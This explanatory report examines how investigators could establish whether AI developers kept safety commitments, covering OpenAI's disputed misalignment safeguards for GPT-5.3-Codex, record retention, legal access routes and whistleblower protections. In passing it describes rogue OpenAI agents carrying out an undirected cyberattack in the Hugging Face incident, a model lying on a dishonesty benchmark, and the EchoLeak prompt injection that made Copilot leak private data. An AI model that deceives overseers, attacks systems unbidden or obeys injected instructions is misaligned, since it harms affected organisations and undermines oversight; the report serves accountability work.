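OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Within a week the Midas Project alleged that some of those safeguards were missing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

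Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, was in force. It has a table that lists the risks and safeguards for each capability level. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column contains the instruction "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers.

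According to the Midas Project, a High rating was enough to trigger this requirement once OpenAI used the model widely inside the company. OpenAI replied that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. In the system card, it conceded that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions.

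The instruction's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. It contains a condition about large-scale internal use but none about autonomy, which OpenAI could easily have added. At least one outsider had read it the same way before the dispute, in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, but qualified the reading with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

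OpenAI's reading has some basis too. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's neighbouring column, on risks. There OpenAI warned that models with long-range autonomy that could bypass its technical safeguards might compromise its ability to track every other risk. If the misalignment safeguards exist only to address that danger, a model without that autonomy would not need them. OpenAI also headed the safeguards column "guidelines", a softer word than "requirements".

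But an appendix to the framework makes it difficult to treat a lack of autonomy as an exemption. The appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has adequately reduced the risk from a misaligned model, and names tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. So OpenAI can use a model's limited autonomy to meet the requirement, but it has to demonstrate that limited autonomy.

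In a second table, in the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that a High rating in any tracked category requires a "misalignment" safeguards report. Read literally, that decides the matter against OpenAI, but OpenAI could argue that the sentence applies only to models capable of long-range autonomy. The literal reading would also have required reports for earlier models that OpenAI had rated High in biology. An investigator should ask whether OpenAI wrote any, because the answer would show how its staff understood the sentence before anyone was arguing about it.

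Taken as a whole, the text better supports the Midas Project's reading of when the requirement applies. That doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI could have complied by showing that the model lacked autonomy. Its spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on each model and advises the company's leaders. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It added that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, less capable model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

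An examiner would also need to establish when the requirement had to be met and whether OpenAI had explained it by then. The requirement concerns internal use, so the deadline may have passed before the public release, but the framework does not define "large-scale". OpenAI did not explain what it had meant until 5 February, so nobody could have used that explanation to interpret the framework before then. If the explanation changed the requirement rather than clarified it, SB 53's rule on material modifications may apply, which requires a developer to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Zhu's collection, assembled by September 2026, contains no labelled version of the Preparedness Framework after version 2. However, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework about thirteen months after version 2, and an examiner of a later incident would need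 to read both.

California's Attorney General has not publicly adopted either reading. In February his office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The enforcement steps it has announced since then concern the Hugging Face incident. In September, however, the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Attorney General does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex in the introduction to the November complaint.

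The disputed sentence may still matter in that case. Shortly after the July incident, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI would have a much weaker case for citing limited autonomy this time, because the agents had carried out a cyberattack that no human directed. It might argue instead that a test run is not a "deployment".

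### Writing statements that a record can settle

A testable statement names the company, the model, the action and the date. The table gives such a statement for the OpenAI requirement and for each of two other commitments that Gallagher describes.

xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit on how often a model may lie on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The examiner would therefore also look for a written exemption that predates the release. The date of the incident matters as well, because Zhu found that xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general criterion in June 2026 and published no account of the change.

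Google promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later that it had run additional ones. To check these statements, an examiner would have to identify the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model's weights) served to users that day.

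| Commitment | Testable statement | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: a model's dishonesty rate on MASK must be below one in two for deployment | The version of Grok Code Fast 1 that xAI deployed had scored below 50% | Original MASK output for the deployed checkpoint, with its date |
| Google: evaluate again after a material increase in performance | By 12 February 2026, Google had run its framework's evaluations on the checkpoint behind the updated Deep Think | Evaluation logs and serving records that identify the same checkpoint |
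| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability | Before GPT-5.3-Codex was in large-scale internal use, the Safety Advisory Group had a safeguards report covering misalignment | The dated report, the group's written decision, and internal usage figures |

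## Which records must exist and how they are preserved

The records that could settle a dispute about a safeguard often don't last long. Companies routinely replace models, edit prompts and delete old logs, and laws on advanced AI seldom require them to stop. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice accept, in the text published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before they learn of the incident, so they need to track that information beforehand.

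### Rebuilding a safeguard at a given hour

To judge Larch's monitor, the investigators in the invented case needed to know how it was set up at 11 p.m. on a particular Saturday. The table lists the records that would help reconstruct the state of such a safeguard.

| Record | What it proves | How companies usually lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and version | Which model acted, and whether anyone can rerun it | They retire the model, or reuse its public name for a newer version |
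| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | What the model had been told to do or avoid | Someone edits the text without saving the old copy |
| Filter version and threshold | What the filter would have blocked | They retrain the filter or overwrite the threshold |
| Configuration and exception history | Whether the safeguard was on, and for which users | The system stores only current settings, or a manager grants an exception in a chat |
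| Monitor alerts and responses | Whether the monitor reacted, and what staff did next | Alerts expire, and staff discuss them in calls or disappearing messages |
| Evaluation logs | Which tests ran, on which checkpoint, with what results | The team keeps the final score and wipes the test environment |
| Approvals and minutes | Who accepted the risk, when, and on what information | Leaders decide orally, or nobody saves the draft they saw |

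Filters show why an investigator needs the exact version and settings. A filter typically scores each request and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose Larch also had a filter with a threshold of 0.8, and on Saturday it scored a request at 0.6 and let it through. On Monday Larch lowers the threshold to 0.5. Anyone who tests the filter on Tuesday will see it block the same request, and may wrongly conclude that it would have blocked it on Saturday. Restoring the old threshold will not fix the test if Larch has also retrained the filter, because the new version may score the request at 0.9 and block it anyway.

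Most of these records are small. A system prompt and a year of configuration changes fit in a few text files, and version control software can keep every earlier version with its date and author. Checkpoints are larger, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only about two terabytes. Security is a better reason than cost to delete a checkpoint, since somebody could steal any stored copy of the weights.

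A company can also lose the ability to run a model while the weights still exist. OpenAI says its researchers had lost access to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, but the company may still have the checkpoint. An investigator should ask separately whether it does.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. After an incident, engineers want to patch the filter and rewrite the prompt quickly, but each change may overwrite the state an investigator needs to see. They can avoid this by copying the affected systems first, as OpenAI did with its compromised server in early July.

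### Records of what an agent did

Settings show how a safeguard should have behaved, but an investigator also has to know what the model saw and did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep three groups of records:

- **Activity logs:** The inputs and outputs of every component, including web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and the decisions of its filters. Each entry should carry a time, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the name of the component.
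- **System documentation:** The exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, and a change log for each version that covers both training and the surrounding software.
- **Tool information:** What the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after. For a shopping site, that state might be the contents of the cart.

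Logging each component separately helps investigators distinguish a badly designed safeguard from one that was not running. If an agent does something harmful, its final output does not show whether the filter examined the action and passed it or never received it. A filter entry with a low score points to weak design. If the log is complete, a missing entry suggests that the filter was off or that the agent bypassed it.

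Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such logs with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal private data. Public advisories were enough to show that Copilot's software had not caught the malicious input. To find out why, Ezell and colleagues write, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and the change logs for both the original defences and the patch.

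Their list is a proposal modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and they did not test which records help solve real cases. It is designed for finding an incident's causes rather than checking whether a developer kept its promises, so it barely covers approvals or how staff responded to alerts. But the Hugging Face incident supports their call for a timestamp on every entry, which OpenAI's transcripts lacked.

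Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep records for a default period, which they can extend if an investigation becomes necessary. They cite Anthropic's practice at the time, which was to keep ordinary inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Because the longer period depends on detection, the logs of an attack that a monitor misses may be gone if nobody notices the attack for six weeks, although they would be the best evidence that the safeguard failed.

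A partial remedy, which the paper also recommends, is to keep logs longer wherever an incident would be more likely or more serious, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Examples include logs from agents that can make purchases from a user's account or that read material about weapons.

### What the law requires developers to keep

California's SB 53 contains a single retention period. A developer that redacts a document it publishes to comply with the act must "retain the unredacted information for five years". The rule does not cover records that the developer never had to publish, such as monitor logs, checkpoints and raw test results. It also does not require a developer to keep an old safety framework that it published in full.

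New York nearly required large developers to record their specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. This duty appeared in an earlier text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Legislature. It was still in the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes to it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

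The amendment replaced the whole text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The act's only retention rule is now the same as California's five-year rule on redacted information. The state office in charge may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It might use that power to demand more records, but the provision does not expressly mention retention.

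The amended act also redefined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The earlier definition included a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the earlier duty to keep test records could have covered a model that a company used only for its own work.

Illinois has gone slightly further. Its act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. The report preserves the auditor's conclusions, but possibly not the evidence behind them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that left the Senate, lets developers restrict auditors from taking notes or from copying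 and keeping materials. An investigator in 2030 might therefore have the auditor's finding that a control worked in 2028, but no sample to check it against.

California's SB 524 requires a police agency that uses AI to write an official report to keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The state's SB 53 has no comparable rule for the company that trained the model.

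Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest and do not cover general-purpose models as such.

For general-purpose models, Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, including evaluation results, which the AI Office can request. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation required of all providers, while the safety chapter covers the additional duties for models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep safety and risk management records for at least ten years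 and serious-incident reports for at least five. Investigators could use these records to help establish what a company decided and which tests it ran, but they cannot rerun a filter if they have only a description of it.

| Record | California, New York and Illinois | EU | Gap for internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and system cards | Five years, but only for text the developer redacted | The Code requires a version number, date and changelog for each framework update | A model that nobody outside uses needs no system card |
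| Risk assessments and test results | No period for the full results | Technical documentation; ten years for risk-management records under the Code | The states receive summaries, but developers need not keep the underlying work |
| Checkpoints, prompts, filters and settings | No duty | Descriptions of the model and its safeguards, but no duty to keep working copies | No duty |
| Alerts and activity logs | No duty | Six months for high-risk systems once the rules apply; five years for incident reports under the Code | No general duty, so a missed incident may leave no log |
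| Approvals and audit reports | Illinois only: audit report for the period of deployment plus five years | Ten years for risk-management records under the Code | The Illinois period depends on a model being deployed to third parties |

The gaps are widest for an unreleased model like the main one in the Hugging Face incident. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks during development too, but it is doubtful whether this commitment covers a research model that will never be sold.

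A developer's own promises can fill some of these gaps. For example, OpenAI has promised to monitor security logs around the clock, which it could hardly do without creating logs, but the promise does not specify how long to keep them. Contracts, insurance policies and other laws may also require particular records.

### When deletion has to stop

The duty to preserve evidence can apply to records that no AI law mentions. In American civil cases, it begins once a company reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be well before anyone sues. OpenAI's duty probably began by 20 July, when staff linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The states' letter demanding that it preserve evidence came later, in August.

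At that point lawyers normally issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep relevant material and suspend automatic deletion. For an AI incident, the hold has to reach the engineers who manage checkpoints, filters and test servers as well as the people who send emails. The company must take reasonable steps to keep what is relevant, but it does not have to save every record it has.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court can do when a company loses electronic information it should have preserved for litigation. The rule applies if the information was lost because the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and it cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss or making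 the company pay for extra searches.

A court can impose the harshest penalties only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. It may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume the same, or decide the whole case against the company. The committee that drafted the rule explained that negligence, even gross negligence, is not enough.

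Larch's monitor log could disappear in ways that lead to very different results:

- Larch deletes it under a 30-day schedule before it has any reason to expect a claim. Rule 37(e) does not apply.
- The hospital's lawyer writes on day 20, and Larch forgets to suspend the schedule. If the log is irreplaceable and its loss hurts the hospital's case, the court can try to repair the damage, but it cannot tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable.
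- An engineer reads the lawyer's letter and deletes the log so that the hospital cannot use it. If the court attributes that intent to Larch, every penalty becomes available.

Companies rarely admit that they intended to keep records out of litigation, so judges infer it from their conduct. While Google was defending an antitrust case brought by Epic Games, it let employees' one-to-one chats disappear after 24 hours and left each employee to decide what to save. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation, and he told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt the company. Staff often discuss alerts or grant exceptions to safeguards in chats like these.

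State courts have their own rules. In California, the 2023 appellate decision *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* held that the duty to preserve records begins when litigation is probable or likely to arise from an event, not when it is merely possible. A developer that loses records through routine deletion after that point cannot rely on the state's protection for good-faith operation of a computer system. Destroying records to obstruct a government investigation can also be a crime.

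### Deletion promises and the ChatGPT logs

Keeping more evidence can mean breaking a promise to delete it. OpenAI faced this conflict in the copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The company normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The publishers argued that deleted conversations might show people using ChatGPT to get around their paywalls.

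On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon its commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the company does not store inputs and outputs.

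In October Wang approved an agreement that released OpenAI from having to preserve newly deleted logs after 26 September. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving conversations from accounts the publishers had identified. The broad order had lasted a little over four months.

The dispute then moved to which conversations the publishers could see. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million conversations and hand it over. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the publishers' claims. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges thought that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules sufficiently protected users.

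The order shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete data, but it is a poor model for investigating a safeguard because it covered the conversations of people unconnected with the dispute and could not recover data that OpenAI had deleted before May. European law allows narrower preservation. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, except for data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

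A developer could reduce the conflict by storing a safeguard's decisions separately from users' words. For each request, it could keep the time, filter version, threshold, score and action taken, and delete the conversation on schedule. These records could still identify someone if they included an account number, so they would need protection too. They could show that the filter was running at a given time, even for a customer whose contract forbids storing conversations but allows this kind of record. But without the conversation, nobody could test whether a better filter would have stopped it.

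### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A company may also say that data is missing when it still has a copy. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

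Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data from its cameras and other systems, and deleted its own copy. Tesla maintained for years that it did not have the data. The plaintiffs eventually hired a hacker who specialised in Tesla's computers to examine a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot unit. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's pointer to it, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them. The hacker recovered crash data and traces showing that the car had uploaded the snapshot. Tesla then found its copy on its servers.

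With the recovered data, the plaintiffs' experts could reconstruct what Autopilot had registered before the impact, instead of relying mainly on the driver's account and the physical damage. The plaintiffs could also tell the jury that Tesla had possessed this evidence all along. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately, and its lawyer described the company's handling of the data as clumsy.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury did not explain its reasons, so we can't tell how much the recovered data contributed. Tesla had a substantial argument in its defense, because the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

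Rule 37(e)'s penalties for lost information no longer applied once the data was found. Courts can use other powers against a party that wrongly withholds evidence or gives incorrect answers about what it has. The plaintiffs still had to pay a specialist to find data that was on Tesla's own server.

Copies of an AI developer's logs may also exist in backups, at a cloud provider or in a customer's own system. In the Larch case, the hospital's servers would probably have recorded the incoming commands even if Larch had deleted the session. A developer that reports a log as missing should therefore have to explain where the system sent copies, who searched those places, and when automatic deletion stopped.

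## Getting access to documents, systems and people

Most of the evidence that survives an incident is on the developer's systems or in its employees' memories. To reach it, an outsider needs a legal power, a contractual right or the developer's permission. The table compares the main routes as of early December 2026.

| Route | What the company has to provide | Speed | How it can resist | Known use on AI developers |
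|---|---|---|---|---|
| State investigative subpoena | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Weeks, or months if disputed | Object, or produce little and make the state go to court | California, on OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission demand | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Weeks, or months if disputed | Ask the commission to narrow it, then wait for a court order | OpenAI and Anthropic |
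| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents and information; access to the model | By a deadline in the request, often after talks | Challenge the decision in the EU's courts, at the risk of a fine | No publicly known use |
| Civil discovery | Documents, data, testimony, inspection of systems | Months to years after a lawsuit begins | Object that a request is irrelevant, too burdensome or privileged | Publishers, on OpenAI |
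| Audit or cooperation clause | Whatever the contract lists | Days to months | Read the clause narrowly, or refuse and risk a claim or lost cover | Rarely public |
| Negotiated visit | Whatever the parties agree | Days to months | Refuse, narrow the scope or redact the report | Several evaluators, at OpenAI |

### Powers to compel evidence

An American regulator can demand records without proof of wrongdoing. A court will generally enforce the demand if the subject is within the agency's authority, the request is clear enough to follow, and the material is reasonably relevant. California's Attorney General can subpoena documents, written answers and testimony before suing anyone, and he served such a subpoena on OpenAI. But the state needs a court order to force a company to comply. If a company answers with public blog posts, as the state accuses OpenAI of doing, the state can ask a judge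 to order a fuller answer, or sue on what it already has and seek the rest through discovery.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has a similar power called a civil investigative demand. It used one in 2023 to ask OpenAI about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. Its current inquiry is much broader. The FTC opened it in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC can use the marketing and safeguarding records to compare what a company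 told consumers with what it did.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A company cannot withhold documents on the ground that they might incriminate it, but executives can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. OpenAI has promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep attracting disproportionate government scrutiny. An agency needs little justification to open an investigation, so an investigation by itself is weak evidence that a company did anything wrong.

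A company that objects to an FTC demand must first try to agree on changes with the agency's staff, and can then petition the commission, normally within 20 days. If the commission denies the petition, the company can still decline to comply until a federal court orders it to. It risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order.

The FTC may also get evidence from outsiders to whom the developer gave access. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency's inquiry extends to METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The investigators' private report was fuller than the public one. A confidentiality agreement usually does not block a government demand, so a government investigator could ask METR for the private report. However, developers may show evaluators less if they expect regulators to collect that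 information afterwards.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request a general-purpose model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, with outside experts if it wishes. It can do this if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model) or by other technical means, including source code.

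A company that refuses access or gives incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the EU power stronger than an American subpoena in one respect, because the Commission can fine the company without first getting a court to order it to comply. However, neither article lets officials search offices or question employees under oath. The articles also may not cover a research model that never goes on the market.

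Civil discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties to a lawsuit, gives the most access to a company. Under the federal rules, a party can demand documents, question witnesses under oath, and inspect or test a system. It can also list a subject and require the company to choose someone to testify about it on the company's behalf. That person has to prepare, so the company can't avoid questions about its monitor by sending an employee who knows nothing about it. But discovery is slow. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations became final at the trial court only in January 2026.

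### Rights under a contract

Insurance policies commonly require the policyholder to cooperate with the insurer's investigation of a claim. The insurer can't enter a server room without permission, but it can withhold payment if the policyholder doesn't cooperate. In many American states, it must first show that the lack of cooperation harmed its position, so a policyholder usually won't lose its cover for producing one log late.

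A business customer may have a right to audit its supplier. Suppliers often limit this to one audit a year, with notice, and offer an existing auditor's report instead of an inspection. That report may not help if the incident happened after the audit. The customer also has to check which records the right covers, because "records relating to the services" probably does not include the developer's own test runs.

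Some laws require stronger clauses. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer must allow the customer to audit and inspect that processing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act gives banks and insurers more extensive rights. If they use a technology supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must give them and their regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A European bank that runs such a function on an AI model may therefore be able to inspect safeguards that other customers can only read about.

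### Visits by agreement

A developer can give outsiders access within days, as OpenAI did with the METR and Redwood researchers, and can show them things regulators don't know to subpoena. But the developer also sets the limits on that access.

OpenAI has since made such visits more regular. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI was among the developers that committed to independent auditing under a nonbinding framework from the Trump administration. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as "embedded assessors".

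Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also see selected alignment evaluations and transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each visitor, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the foundation's board, will get the unredacted findings.

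Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal-only, so an assessor working under the same terms could have tested it but not published the results. Transluce can, however, publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months, also has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These disclosures let readers tell whether an assessor found no problems or was unable to look for them.

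On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, but Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to this. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI is running it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. The pilots examine OpenAI's current evaluations and models, so someone investigating a past incident would have to negotiate access to the old records separately.

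### Reports that companies keep privileged

After an incident, a company's lawyers often hire the technical experts themselves, partly because American law can then protect the experts' work from discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer understand the facts. The work-product doctrine covers documents prepared because of expected litigation, though an opponent can sometimes obtain them by showing a substantial need for them.

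Legal privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If Larch's lawyers hire an expert to study the gap in its monitor log, the expert's report may be privileged, but the hospital could still demand the log itself and question the engineer who switched the monitor off.

Federal courts have ordered companies to hand over forensic reports in three well-known data-breach cases, each for somewhat different reasons.

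**Capital One (2020).** The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant when a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans. The bank's law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work on the same payment terms. Capital One first paid from a budget it had labelled "business critical", and later gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court asked whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report without any prospect of a lawsuit. Capital One did not show that Mandiant wouldn't have, so the court rejected the bank's claim of work-product protection.

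**Clark Hill (2021).** A Chinese dissident sued the law firm Clark Hill after hackers obtained his confidential information. The firm argued that it had run two investigations, an ordinary one by its usual security supplier and a separate one for its lawyers by the consultancy Duff & Phelps. The judge saw no sign that the ordinary investigation had produced comparable findings. Clark Hill had shared the Duff & Phelps report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving security. The judge decided that Clark Hill had wanted security expertise more than legal advice, so neither protection applied.

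In **Rutter's (2021)**, lawyers for a chain of convenience stores hired the investigation company Kroll after alerts about a possible theft of payment-card data. Under the contract, Kroll was to find out whether a theft had occurred and how far it went. The chain's representative testified that he had not been expecting a lawsuit at that point. The court ordered the chain to disclose Kroll's report, and also rejected attorney-client privilege because the report concerned facts rather than legal advice.

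These decisions show that hiring an expert through a lawyer is not enough to keep the expert's work from being disclosed. A company has a better claim to withhold it if the company also commissions a separate, ordinary investigation, gives the lawyers' expert a different task, and restricts who reads that expert's findings. Target did this after its 2013 breach. One team investigated for the card companies and another advised Target's lawyers, and a federal court protected most of the second team's work.

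OpenAI's use of CrowdStrike has features of both patterns. The company published its own technical report and let outside researchers write another, which supports the argument that CrowdStrike's work for the lawyers was separate. But OpenAI told the public that CrowdStrike had validated key findings. The state could argue that reassuring the public is a business purpose, and that OpenAI should not rely on CrowdStrike's conclusion while withholding the work behind it. A judge would want to see the contract, the invoices and a list of everyone who received the findings. California's lawsuit is in a state court, which applies the state's own privilege law and need not follow the three federal decisions.

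Supporters of privilege argue that a company investigates more honestly if its opponents will not receive the result. An engineer may admit a mistake to the company's lawyer but not in a report that a plaintiff will read to a jury. Without protection, a careful company might not ask for a written report, which would leave less evidence for everyone and make the fault harder to repair.

The counterargument is that privilege already discourages useful reports. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to breaches. They found that lawyers often told forensic companies to leave out recommendations, limited contact between those companies and the client's staff, and restricted who could read the findings. Some lawyers wanted nothing in writing. Lawyers have reason to avoid recommendations because, in Clark Hill, the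 firm lost its protection partly because its report included them.

Both arguments have merit, and an investigator can avoid much of the conflict by asking for the logs, configuration files and ordinary incident tickets rather than the lawyers' report. The problem is harder when an expert ran a test that nobody can repeat, for example on a model the company has since retired. A company that wants others to rely on its account of the test should record the raw results outside the privileged report.

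### Employees as witnesses

Employees can explain things that aren't in any log, such as why the on-call staff ignored an alert, and they know which records to ask for. But they risk their jobs by talking, and the law protects them only in certain circumstances.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The act protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

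The act does not protect a disclosure to a journalist or an outside evaluator. It also does not protect contractors or employees in other jobs, though California's general whistleblower law covers many employees who report a suspected violation to the government or a supervisor. According to the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight, the act's remedies are injunctions and attorneys' fees, so an employee who wins might get the job back but no damages under this act. Federal law can reward an insider who exposes fraud against the government, which is a much stronger incentive where it applies.

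EU law covers more people. The Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. They can report directly to a regulator and, in some circumstances, to the public. If someone shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that its actions were justified. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but European employment protections may not apply against an American employer.

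### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. News of the dismissals first appeared on 1 October, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

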